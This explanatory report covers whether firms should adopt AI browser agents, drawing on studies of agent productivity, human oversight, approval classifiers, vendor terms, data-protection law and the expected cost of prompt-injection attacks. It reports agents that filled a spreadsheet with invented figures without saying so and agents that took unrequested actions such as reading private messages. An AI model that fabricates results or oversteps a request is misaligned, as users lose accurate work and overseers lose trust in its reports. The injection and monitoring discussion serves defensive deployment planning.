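*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's Comet browser and its agent between July and October 2025. Of the requests to the agent, 36% fell under "Productivity & Workflow", a category that includes email, documents, spreadsheets and banking. Professional use accounted for 30% of requests and personal use for 55%. People tended to return to the same kinds of task, which suggests that they found the agent useful. But the study didn't measure how long tasks would have taken by hand or whether the agent did them correctly, so the 36% figure doesn't show that the agent made people more productive.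 Five of the six authors work at Perplexity.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people on 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, hired three qualified freelancers for each task and gave the same tasks to four agent set-ups. The agents took 88.3% less time on tasks that both completed successfully, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while two of the set-ups cost $0.94 and $2.39, not counting the time spent checking the results. In one task, an agent couldn't read the figures on scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible numbers and didn't mention the problem. An accounts clerk would have to compare every figure with the original bills to discover this.

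Some of the freelancers used AI tools themselves. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and correct the output. The second figure is weak evidence because, by the paper's percentages, only about twelve of the 48 recorded sessions involved AI, and the freelancer handed over the whole task in only about three of those. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and the less expert ones may have been more likely to hand everything over.

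The closest 2026 study to a controlled time trial is *Beyond Chat and Clicks*, which compared three ways of completing tasks in web applications. An agent working alone was the fastest but got only 79.2% of tasks right. People with a chat assistant took 241.5 seconds on average and got 91.7% right. People using DOMSTEER, a tool that changes the live page to guide the user, took 181.7 seconds and got every task right, though the difference in accuracy between the two groups of people could be due to chance. No users took part in the agent-only condition, so the agent's time doesn't include anyone checking its work.

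Studies that let people choose the tasks may leave out sensitive work. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), blind participants tried computer-use agents on desktop applications, and some avoided tasks that involved banking, passwords or personal documents. The success rates therefore cover only the tasks that participants were willing to give the agents.

Vendors' figures have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let Claude Code, its programming agent, work without individual approvals propose about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose that setting, so they may have been more productive anyway, and the number of code changes is weak evidence of how much time an agent would save on invoices.

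### The net saving on one invoice

An organisation can estimate its own saving by timing a few parts of the job. Let $M$ be the time a task takes by hand, $b$ the time to brief the agent, $c$ the time to check its work, $r$ the time to redo a failed task and $p$ the probability that the agent succeeds. The average net saving per task is

$S = M - b - c - (1 - p)r.$

Suppose an invoice with many line items takes the clerk 20 minutes by hand. Briefing the agent takes 2 minutes and checking the result takes 4. Redoing a failed invoice takes 25 minutes, because the clerk first has to find and remove the agent's entries. If the agent succeeds 85% of the time,

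$S = 20 - 2 - 4 - 0.15 \times 25 = 10.25 \text{ minutes}.$

If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the saving falls to 4 minutes. At 50%, which is roughly what the best agents achieve in several benchmarks of longer work, the saving is 1.5 minutes.

Approval prompts reduce the saving further. If the clerk spends 6 minutes per invoice answering them, the saving falls to about 4 minutes at an 85% success rate, and at 60% the agent adds 2 minutes to the clerk's work. The prompts raise the success rate needed to break even from 44% to 68%.

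The agent's running time isn't in the formula because the clerk can do other things while the agent runs. If the clerk has to watch it, that time counts too.

The formula also assumes that the clerk catches every failure. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time and the clerk notices only half of the failures. The clerk then redoes 20 invoices in 100 instead of 40, and the apparent saving rises from 4 minutes to 9, but the other 20 invoices contain errors that nobody has noticed. A time study that doesn't verify the finished work would therefore make a careless checker look more productive than a careful one.

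### Whether people notice an agent's errors

Small studies suggest that people miss many errors even when checking is their only job. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve participants, of people supervising Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that works in a browser.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway. Another read in the agent's log that it had put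 three items in a shopping basket, when the basket contained two.

In the second study, participants judged finished work using three kinds of summary. They recognised the fewest wrong answers (39%) with a flowchart of the agent's steps, because a sensible-looking process made them trust the result. They recognised the most (65%) with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. For the clerk, such a list might include "assumed that the invoice is in euros".

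Participants took an average of 6.5 to 8.7 minutes to check each task, although that includes time spent explaining their thoughts aloud. If the clerk's check took eight minutes instead of four, the time saved at an 85% success rate would fall from about 10 minutes to about 6.

For the third study, the researchers built an improved display around the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. A better display could therefore help the clerk check invoices faster without making the invoices more reliable.

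The percentages are rough because each study had only twelve people, most of them at ease with technology. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found much the same with 36 people who supervised an agent on programming tasks. Participants often missed defects in the agent's work that produced no visible failure, while feeling highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect. An example in the clerk's job is comparing the number of invoices with the number of emails.

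How much checking an agent needs also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. A likely reason is that the second system gave better signals about which results to check. If each check took four minutes, the first system would need about 38 more minutes of review per hundred tasks.

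### Approval prompts and fading attention

Judging a single action at an approval prompt should be easier than judging a finished task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether it is. The 113 participants didn't work in software, so they were more like the clerk than like the programmers in most other studies. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

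| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| A model approves safe actions and refers the rest to the user | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

Even when participants had to approve every action, they allowed 40% of the ones they hadn't requested. The figure falls to 32% without a phone call to confirm a flight, which 88% of participants allowed and many may have welcomed. But 12 of the 34 people in this group let the agent read private messages it didn't need.

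In the second arrangement, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but users still approved 46% of them, so referral often failed to stop these actions.

Rules set in advance did worst because participants chose "ask" for 81% of them, which sent most decisions back to prompts. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for access to private data, although that rule would have blocked nothing the task needed. Participants felt equally in control in all three arrangements.

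The study lasted about eleven minutes and put nobody's real data or money at risk, so people might be more careful at work, though they might be less careful by late afternoon. Participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each prompt. At that speed, the clerk's six minutes per invoice would cover about 45 prompts.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, it changed the text of one approval prompt to describe a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

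The result is more informative than the better-known finding that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if that share of the requests were harmless. Only a test that includes known bad requests can show whether people are paying attention.

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent work without approving its actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

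That interpretation is plausible for programming, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. It applies less well to the clerk, who can't recall an email once the agent has sent it to the wrong supplier. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also set limits beforehand, work out plans with the agent, watch it in real time and review the results. Some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, but few office tasks come with such tests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners monitored agents more or less closely depending on time, fatigue and how risky the task felt.

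### Claude in Chrome's change to a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped requiring approval for every action in Claude in Chrome and let its classifier decide instead. In late October, it began making this the default in most of its apps, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing theirs. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), products differed on this before then, with ChatGPT Agent asking for approval of sensitive operations and Comet proceeding on its own once started.

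The main evidence for the change comes from the coding study. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Using both together would have blocked 89.6%, so these testers added almost nothing to the classifier.

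Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This supports the change but doesn't prove that the classifier caused the difference, because users chose their own settings and may have used each setting for different work.

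The classifier also rarely interrupts people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions by the company's staff. If the clerk's agent took 45 actions per invoice and the same rate applied, the classifier would wrongly block about one action every five or six invoices.

The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so their 13.6% may not predict how well a clerk would protect an employer's bank account. The study also compares the classifier with people who answered dozens of prompts about code. An accountant who sees one prompt a day about a changed account number might do much better.

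The classifier does worse when an agent goes too far in trying to be helpful. The earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions of this kind, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" some proposed code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite its history. A request to "sort out this supplier's record" is equally vague. Anthropic warns that the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

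Another weakness is that the Claude Code classifier, like Google's critic model, by design doesn't receive the content the agent has read. Anthropic uses the same mechanism in its browser agent, so the classifier there may also be unable to check an account number against the invoice. The clerk can make that check if the prompt shows the number and the clerk looks at it.

An outside test provides little evidence of how well the classifier works, because the attacks rarely succeeded even without safeguards. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its models through a browser connection built for the test. With the classifier on, none of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded, but the average success rate with no safeguards was only 0.09%.

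On balance, the change makes sense for the many small clicks and keystrokes in a task, because people don't examine prompts about them anyway. The evidence doesn't justify removing human approval from the few actions that could do lasting harm. The clerk's employer can keep that approval by having a second person confirm changed bank details in the finance portal, whatever the agent's settings. That person would see few requests, and people seem to examine some kinds of request more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

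Researchers are looking for something between constant prompts and a classifier that users can't inspect. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposals and compares them with five commercial agents. According to Yan's summary of the findings, current products often force users to choose between those two extremes. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), by another team that included University of Washington researchers, studies how people make permission decisions in order to predict them automatically. Predicting decisions could reduce the number of prompts, but a system that learned from people like Yan's participants might also learn to approve access to private messages.

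### Browser agents and direct connections

An organisation can avoid some of this supervision by connecting the agent directly to its software. Instead of reading and clicking on a page, the agent calls a named operation, such as "create draft invoice", with the supplier, date and amount, and the software returns a result. Many such connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and call the operations that a service offers.

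| | Browser agent | Direct connection |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to the model | Whatever the harness captures from the page | What the operation returns |
| Possible actions | Most things the user can do on the site | Only the operations on offer |
| Where to set limits | Sites, user accounts and approval prompts | Each operation, before it runs |
| Older systems and supplier portals | Usually works | Often unavailable |

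Limiting the operations an agent can perform protects the finance system much as a restricted account does. Direct connections also suit the way agents tend to work. Wang and colleagues compared agents with freelancers and found that the agents wrote and ran programs for nearly every task, even when they could have used the same graphical interfaces as people.

A direct connection can still be unsafe. A supplier's email can contain a hidden instruction no matter how the agent retrieves it, and a badly designed operation may return the entire staff list. Yan notes that no central authority checks whether an MCP operation matches its description. Yan had a model sort operations by their consequences so that a user's rules could apply to them, but this failed to stop 14% of the operations that a "never" rule should have blocked.

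Browser access can have some of the precision of a direct connection. *AC4A* (2026) presents a system that lets a user grant access to, say, only the July entries in a calendar. The browser agent then sees a limited version of the page the user sees. But somebody first has to describe each application's data and actions to the system, and the owner of an old supplier portal has little reason to do that work.

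Browser agents therefore remain attractive for such systems, though nobody knows how much office work depends on them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, notes that little evidence exists about which environments agents work in or how constrained those environments are.

The clerk's employer can combine methods within the task. A direct connection could fetch messages from the invoice mailbox alone, while the browser agent works in a profile logged in only to the finance portal. The agent would still read email text while it has access to the portal, but it would no longer see the rest of the clerk's inbox.

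Whether to connect the portal as well depends partly on how long the company will keep it. Suppose the work takes the IT department 40 hours and saves the clerk six minutes of prompts per invoice. The time saved would equal the time spent after 400 invoices, or 20 weeks at 20 invoices a week. If the company plans to replace the portal in three months, it would do better to keep using the browser agent with a restricted account, or to enter the invoices by hand.

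## What guidance, law, contracts and certificates require

An employer that uses a browser agent remains legally responsible for what the agent reads and sends. Analysts and vendors disagree about whether employers should allow such agents. The main privacy laws don't mention browser agents, but they require certain contracts and assessments before an agent opens a page containing personal data. Several vendors exclude the browser feature from their health-data agreements, so vendors' terms often determine whether an agent can be used with patient records.

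### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's concerns, including hijacked agents, wrong purchases, stolen logins and company data reaching the vendor's cloud. Gartner expected agents to keep making mistakes, so it thought organisations with a low tolerance for risk might need to keep blocking these browsers for longer. According to Techzine, Gartner didn't think partial measures, such as blocking email functions, would make them safe.

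The best argument for blocking is that waiting does less harm than a leak. A company that starts too early may leak a contract it can never recall, while waiting a year would only lose it the time saved on the clerk's invoices, perhaps three hours a week.

Gartner meant the block to be temporary. In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, Gartner recommends later pilots with staff who understand AI well, limited to low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data or critical applications. A Japanese edition of the article, *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (Xu, 2026), advises companies already running pilots to turn off data retention and have users regularly delete stored history.

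Gartner doesn't appear to have withdrawn the advice. *Gartner Predicts AI Agent Sprawl and Outlines Prevention Steps* (Mousicos, 2026) reports six steps for governing AI agents that Gartner published in April, but those concern agents in general. Since the original advice, however, OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas, one of Gartner's two main examples, and administrators can now restrict agents centrally in ways that Atlas didn't allow.

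Gartner's definition is also hard to apply. It covers any browser that has an AI sidebar and can act on websites, which Thurrott's *Gartner* notes includes Microsoft Edge, the browser that comes with Windows. Yet Gartner named Edge as an attractive option for companies that already keep sensitive data in Microsoft 365. The two positions are compatible if the block applies only to browsers whose cloud service the company hasn't reviewed and approved.

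Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* argues that a ban leaves the underlying problem in place, because an employee can paste the same confidential document into a chatbot. AI agents are also already part of Word, Slack and other office software that no company can easily ban. Employees who want to automate a dull task will find another tool. The article recommends security products by name but gives no evidence that they stop these attacks.

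The comparison with a chatbot is only partly right, because an ordinary chatbot receives only what the employee pastes and can't change a supplier's bank details. The argument about workarounds is stronger. Verizon found that most AI users at work use accounts their employer doesn't control, but its figures don't separate employers with bans from those without, so they can't show that bans lead employees to use AI where their employer can't see it.

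Vendors recommend managed adoption instead of a ban. Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025) advises customers to begin with a short list of approved sites. Microsoft also offers to detect sensitive prompts and uploads on common consumer AI services, record or block them, and send the employee to Copilot. This deals with workarounds better than a ban does, but it directs customers towards Microsoft's own product and requires its expensive E5 licence, plus usage charges. It also works only while the employee is signed in to Edge for Business with a work account.

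Google's version applies an employee's access rules to the agent. Berschadski explains that the agent therefore can't export data the employee isn't allowed to export. This changes little for the accounts clerk, because the clerk is allowed to open the inbox and edit supplier records.

Some organisations pass on outside warnings without setting rules of their own. *Gartner*, a news item on the University of Hong Kong's data protection site, relays Gartner's advice to block AI browsers. Staff who read it learn that Gartner is worried, but not whether the university permits an agent to open a student's file.

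### Guidance from governments

Most government guidance concerns AI agents in general. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. IMDA recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers and access before deployment, decide where a person must approve its actions, test and monitor it, and train the people who use it. The restricted portal account and the second check on bank details would both follow from this advice. The approval step is the hardest to get right, given how many unrequested actions Yan's participants let through.

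In a report on agentic AI published the same month, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, held organisations responsible for data protection in the agents they deploy, however autonomously those agents work. In the United States, the standards agency NIST was still gathering evidence in January, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents. Britain's NCSC, as discussed earlier, recommends planning for the worst that a hijacked agent could do.

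These documents help an organisation design a deployment, but none of them sets a maximum attack success rate or error rate for an agent.

### Duties under the GDPR

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a processor. When the clerk's agent reads supplier emails through a business account, the employer is the controller and the model's developer is normally a processor.

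**Contract.** Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor acts only on the controller's documented instructions, keeps the data secure and deletes or returns it when the service ends. An employee who uses a personal account bypasses that contract. Administrators can create a similar problem by accident, because Google says that staff given Gemini in Chrome without a qualifying Workspace edition use it under consumer terms.

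Article 5 makes **data minimisation** a legal duty. This applies both to what the employer sends to the developer and to what the agent types into a form. So preparing a short file first, as in the insurance example, makes compliance much easier to show.

**Security.** Article 32 requires protection appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost, and regular testing of that protection. An employer doesn't break the law merely because an attack might succeed, but it must be able to explain why its measures were reasonable. That would be difficult after a theft from an inbox if the agent was allowed to open any website and nobody had considered restricting it. The employer must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a leak of personal data, unless the leak is unlikely to harm anyone.

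**Impact assessment.** Article 35 requires a written assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk, such as large-scale use of health data. The controller describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. An agent that handles a few supplier contacts may not need an assessment, but a hospital's agent almost certainly does.

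The controller also has to review the assessment when the risk changes, which can happen quickly with these products. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described a browser that worked only on public pages and could not sign in to websites. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August. An assessment that approved the cloud browser because it couldn't reach private accounts would have been out of date within weeks.

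### Health data, payment cards and professional secrecy

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to most healthcare providers, to health insurers and to companies that handle patient data for them. Before a hospital lets such a company receive identifiable patient data, the two must sign a business associate agreement, which limits how the company may use the data and requires it to protect them. If no agreement covers the browser feature, the hospital violates HIPAA as soon as the harness sends a patient's page to the developer, even if the agent does the job perfectly and no attacker is involved.

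HIPAA's minimum necessary rule also requires reasonable efforts to use and disclose only as much patient data as the purpose requires. Disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment are exempt, but that exemption doesn't cover a hospital sending pages to a software company for clerical work. A signed agreement therefore doesn't entitle the hospital to send the whole record when the agent needs only an appointment date.

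Merchants that take payment cards agree by contract to follow an industry standard, PCI DSS, which forbids them to keep a card's security code after the bank authorises the payment. If an agent's screenshot shows the code, the agent's developer may store it with the conversation, which is the kind of copy the standard is meant to prevent. A merchant that lets the agent see full card numbers also has to treat the developer as a service provider with access to card data. The simplest solution is to keep agents off pages that display full card numbers.

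Lawyers, doctors and some other professionals owe a separate duty of confidentiality. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) calls for a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters information about the case into a generative AI tool that learns from its inputs. A vendor's promise not to train on business data reduces that concern, but the lawyer still has to judge whether the agent might paste a client's name into a search box.

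### What a certificate shows

Vendors often answer questions about security by listing their certificates. Three of them come up most often.

| Document | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | A service company's controls for security and, if the company includes them, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The organisation's system for managing information security |
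| ISO 42001 certificate | The organisation's system for managing the development, supply or use of AI |

A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of a company's controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. An auditor might take a sample of employees who left the company and check that each lost access to customer data on time. This is useful evidence about the developer's staff and its servers, which may store copies of the clerk's emails for weeks.

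None of these audits is designed to measure how often an agent obeys a hidden instruction. Nine months after Anthropic released its November 2025 safeguards, better attacks exposed their weakness. A certificate issued that November could still have been valid, because Anthropic's procedures could have stayed the same.

Vendors sometimes overstate what a certificate shows. Google (2024) wrote that ISO 42001 "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly", but the standard sets requirements for the management system around an AI product, such as assigning responsibility and assessing risks. A company can meet these requirements and still release an agent that leaks sensitive data.

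A more immediate problem is that a company's certificate may not cover its browser product, so a buyer who checks only that the company holds one could miss the exclusion. When Google (2025) introduced the administrator settings for Gemini in Chrome, it stated that none of the certificates held for the Gemini app, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, applied to the browser feature at launch. OpenAI likewise excluded its former browser, Atlas, from its SOC 2 and ISO attestations, and told customers not to use the browser with regulated, confidential or production data (*ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*).

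### What the four vendors' terms cover

The table lists the vendors' published terms and administrator settings. "Confirm" marks a point a buyer should settle with the vendor in writing.

| | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT's browser tools | Gemini in Chrome | Copilot in Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Confirm | Atlas excluded; confirm for its successors | Excluded at launch in 2025; confirm now | Confirm |
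| HIPAA agreement | Not covered | Cloud browser not covered; Chrome extension not listed | Feature blocked for signatories at launch in 2025; confirm now | Confirm |
| Retention | Zero data retention unavailable | Captured content kept with the conversation | Confirm the period | Prompts, responses and files stay in the customer's tenant; confirm the period |
| Record of the agent's actions | Sessions saved in the user's history; confirm audit logs | No separate complete record for the Chrome extension | Usage reports; browser history marks background pages the agent opened | Separate agent logs planned |
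| Approved-site list | Available | Available | Available | Required in the preview |

All four vendors now let administrators choose the sites an agent may use, which makes this the easiest protection to obtain, but the controls differ. Microsoft keeps its agent unavailable until the administrator has listed at least one site, but it also offers a ready-made list of common work sites that an administrator can switch on with one setting. An organisation that wants a short list has to leave the ready-made list off or block the sites it doesn't need.

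OpenAI's controls are the most detailed. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, an administrator can block all sites by default, allow particular ones, and control uploads and downloads separately. Employees can't override these limits. However, each rule applies to an entire origin, so it can't allow the agent to use the portal's invoice page while blocking the page with bank details on the same site. The order of policies also matters. If a policy for the accounts department is set to "Stops after match", the software skips every policy below it, including company-wide restrictions. Administrators can and should preview the result for one employee before saving.

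Google's outdated administrator page describes auto browse as unavailable to managed users, although Google announced it for eligible Workspace customers in the United States in April. An administrator who trusted the page might leave the feature unconfigured. According to *AI-powered workflows from OS to browser* (Lynda, 2026), auto browse does not carry out administrative actions in the Google Admin console. This limit is sensible because a hijacked agent there could change settings for the whole company.

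Anthropic turns its extension on by default for Team plans but not for Enterprise plans. A small company on a Team plan may therefore have a browser agent available to everyone before anyone has assessed it.

A vendor that promises not to train on an organisation's data may still keep copies of it, so retention needs a separate check. Claude takes a screenshot of the active tab when the user opens the side panel, and on most plans the session then goes into the user's history. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* adds that the automatic check on Claude's actions can receive the latest screenshot, and that Anthropic can keep a copy with its record of the check. The browser version of the check therefore receives more page content than the one in Claude Code. This could help it detect a wrong account number if the screenshot shows the invoice, but it can also leave another copy of whatever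 was on the screen.

On the same page, Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension for legal documents, medical information, work accounts with sensitive company data or sites that hold other people's personal information. Taken literally, this would rule out much of the work Anthropic sells the extension for. It would exclude the clerk's inbox and probably the finance portal. Yet Anthropic also recommends that organisations handling sensitive data use a restrictive list of approved sites. The stricter advice may be meant for individuals without such a list, but Anthropic doesn't limit it to them. A company that ignored the stricter advice would find it harder to argue afterwards that its security had been appropriate, particularly as Anthropic makes users responsible for everything Claude does in the browser.

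### A hospital clerk and a patient portal

Suppose a clerk at an American hospital wants an agent to read appointment requests in the patient portal and enter them in the scheduling system. Each request shows the patient's name, date of birth and reason for the visit, and the page beside it may show test results. Before the agent opens the portal, the hospital needs several documents:

1. **A business associate agreement that covers the browser feature.** An agreement for the vendor's chatbot may not extend to it.
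2. **A risk analysis that includes the agent.** HIPAA's security rules already require one for systems that hold electronic patient data. This one has to consider hijacking, misread dates and what the developer stores.
3. **A written limit on what the agent may see.** The best way to enforce it is a portal account that shows appointment requests and no test results.
4. **Permission for automated access**, if another company runs the portal and its terms restrict such access.
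5. **Instructions for staff and a procedure for incidents**, including who checks the entries and where the hospital will find a record of what the agent did.

The first document already rules out Claude in Chrome. Anthropic lists the extension as available to hospitals but outside its agreement, and tells them to process patient data only with features it marks as covered. Another part of the list excludes only sending data to third parties through the extension, which a hospital might read as permission to use it on the hospital's own portal. But Anthropic's safety page excludes the extension even after an administrator has turned it on.

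With ChatGPT, the answer depends on which browser the clerk uses. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* excludes browser use in the cloud. It covers ChatGPT's work mode run locally in the desktop app, but doesn't mention the browser inside that app or the Chrome extension. OpenAI warns that features missing from the list are not automatically covered, so the hospital would need a written answer about the clerk's browser. Even for covered local tools, the agreement protects only the patient data that reach OpenAI, and doesn't extend to the clerk's computer or the portal.

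Google (2025) announced in October that it would block Gemini in Chrome for customers who had signed its HIPAA agreement. Bloomtext's *Is Google Workspace HIPAA Compliant?*, a vendor's blog post, also describes the feature as explicitly excluded, but the hospital should rely on Google's own current list. For Copilot in Edge, the hospital should ask Microsoft to confirm that its agreement covers the browsing agent as well as the rest of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

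Another option for a hospital with programmers is Computer Use, which lets Claude operate a screen through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic's agreement covers it if the hospital has signed the agreement and had Anthropic enable the service for patient data. The hospital would have to build and secure its own harness. It might also have to accept a newer version of the agreement, because some features are covered only under versions accepted after particular dates in December 2025 and April 2026.

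Coverage doesn't make this option safer against attack. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Claude Computer Use sometimes followed planted instructions, so the hospital would need to test its own harness with made-up patients before connecting it to the portal.

A direct connection to the scheduling system would reduce the data the model receives, but the hospital would still need to check whether the AI vendor's agreement covers the connection. Anthropic's agreement also excludes its connectors to other software. OpenAI's covers plugins, but the hospital still has to check its own terms with whoever runs the connected system.

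A hospital in the EU would need a processor contract instead of a business associate agreement, a legal basis for using health data and, almost certainly, an impact assessment. A clerk at any hospital without these documents can still use an agent on public pages, for example to compare the opening hours of nearby pharmacies, in a browser profile that isn't logged in to the portal.

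## What test results would justify adoption

An organisation has to work out its own maximum attack success rate, because neither data protection law nor the usual certificates set one. That maximum depends on how often the agent will meet an attack, how much harm a successful attack would do and how much the agent's work is worth. An accounts department and a hospital can therefore be right to make different decisions based on the same test result.

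### The expected loss on one task

Let $e$ be the chance that a task exposes the agent to an attack, $q$ the attack success rate per attempt, and $L$ the average loss when an attack succeeds. The expected attack loss per task is then $eqL$. Let $C$ be the expected cost of errors and oversharing that nobody catches, and $V$ the value of the time saved, after subtracting the time for briefing, checking and redoing failed work. On average, the agent is worth using if

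$eqL + C < V.$

The amounts and exposure rates in this example are illustrative. Suppose the agent saves the clerk's employer £8 per invoice, and a successful attack costs £2 million because the attacker redirects a large payment. Suppose too that one invoice in 200 contains an error that nobody catches, at an average cost of £300. Then $C$ is £1.50, which leaves £6.50 per invoice to cover losses from attacks. For $q$, the table uses two rates from Anthropic's August test, 3.8% for Opus 5 without safeguards and 0.3% for Fable 5 with them. Because these are different models, the gap between the rates doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards.

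| Tasks that meet an attack | Attack loss per task at 3.8% | Attack loss per task at 0.3% | Success rate at which the agent breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £0.76 | £0.06 | 32.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | £7.60 | £0.60 | 3.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | £76 | £6 | 0.325% |

If one task in 100,000 encounters an attack, either attack success rate is acceptable. If one in 1,000 does, the higher rate costs more than nine times what the agent saves, while the lower rate leaves a margin of 50p. In the middle row, the higher rate costs £7.60 in attacks and £1.50 in errors, which together exceed the £8 saving.

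The two success rates differ by a factor of 13, and the exposure rates in the table by a factor of 100. An organisation usually knows much less about its exposure than about the success rate.

### How often an agent meets an attack

The best public estimate of how common prompt injections are on the web comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched the pages at 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. An agent that opened ten random pages per task would meet an injection about once every 12,400 tasks.

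For the clerk, this figure is too high in one way, because website operators had placed about four fifths of the injections on their own sites, and the most common ones told an AI system to return random numbers or tell a story. Visitors' comments and posts accounted for only 127 pages, or one in 9.4 million, and not all of those were attempts to steal data. The figure is too low in another way, because, like Google's scan of the same archive, it leaves out injections that are unusually worded or in private inboxes.

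The clerk's employer can estimate the exposure rate better by counting tasks and malicious emails. At 20 invoices a week, the agent does about 1,000 tasks a year. One malicious email getting past the mail filter each year would make the exposure rate 1 in 1,000. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would require the department to receive only one such email per century. The bottom row of the table is therefore the realistic one for an inbox that strangers can write to. An agent that reads only pages outsiders can't edit may be safer than the top row shows.

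The employer can change $L$ more easily than the other two factors. If a restricted account and a second person's approval cap the loss at £20,000, the £76 in the bottom row falls to £0.76. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, has suggested what to record for such an estimate. Its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, the number and sensitivity of the records it can open, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake.

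### Why a good average is not enough

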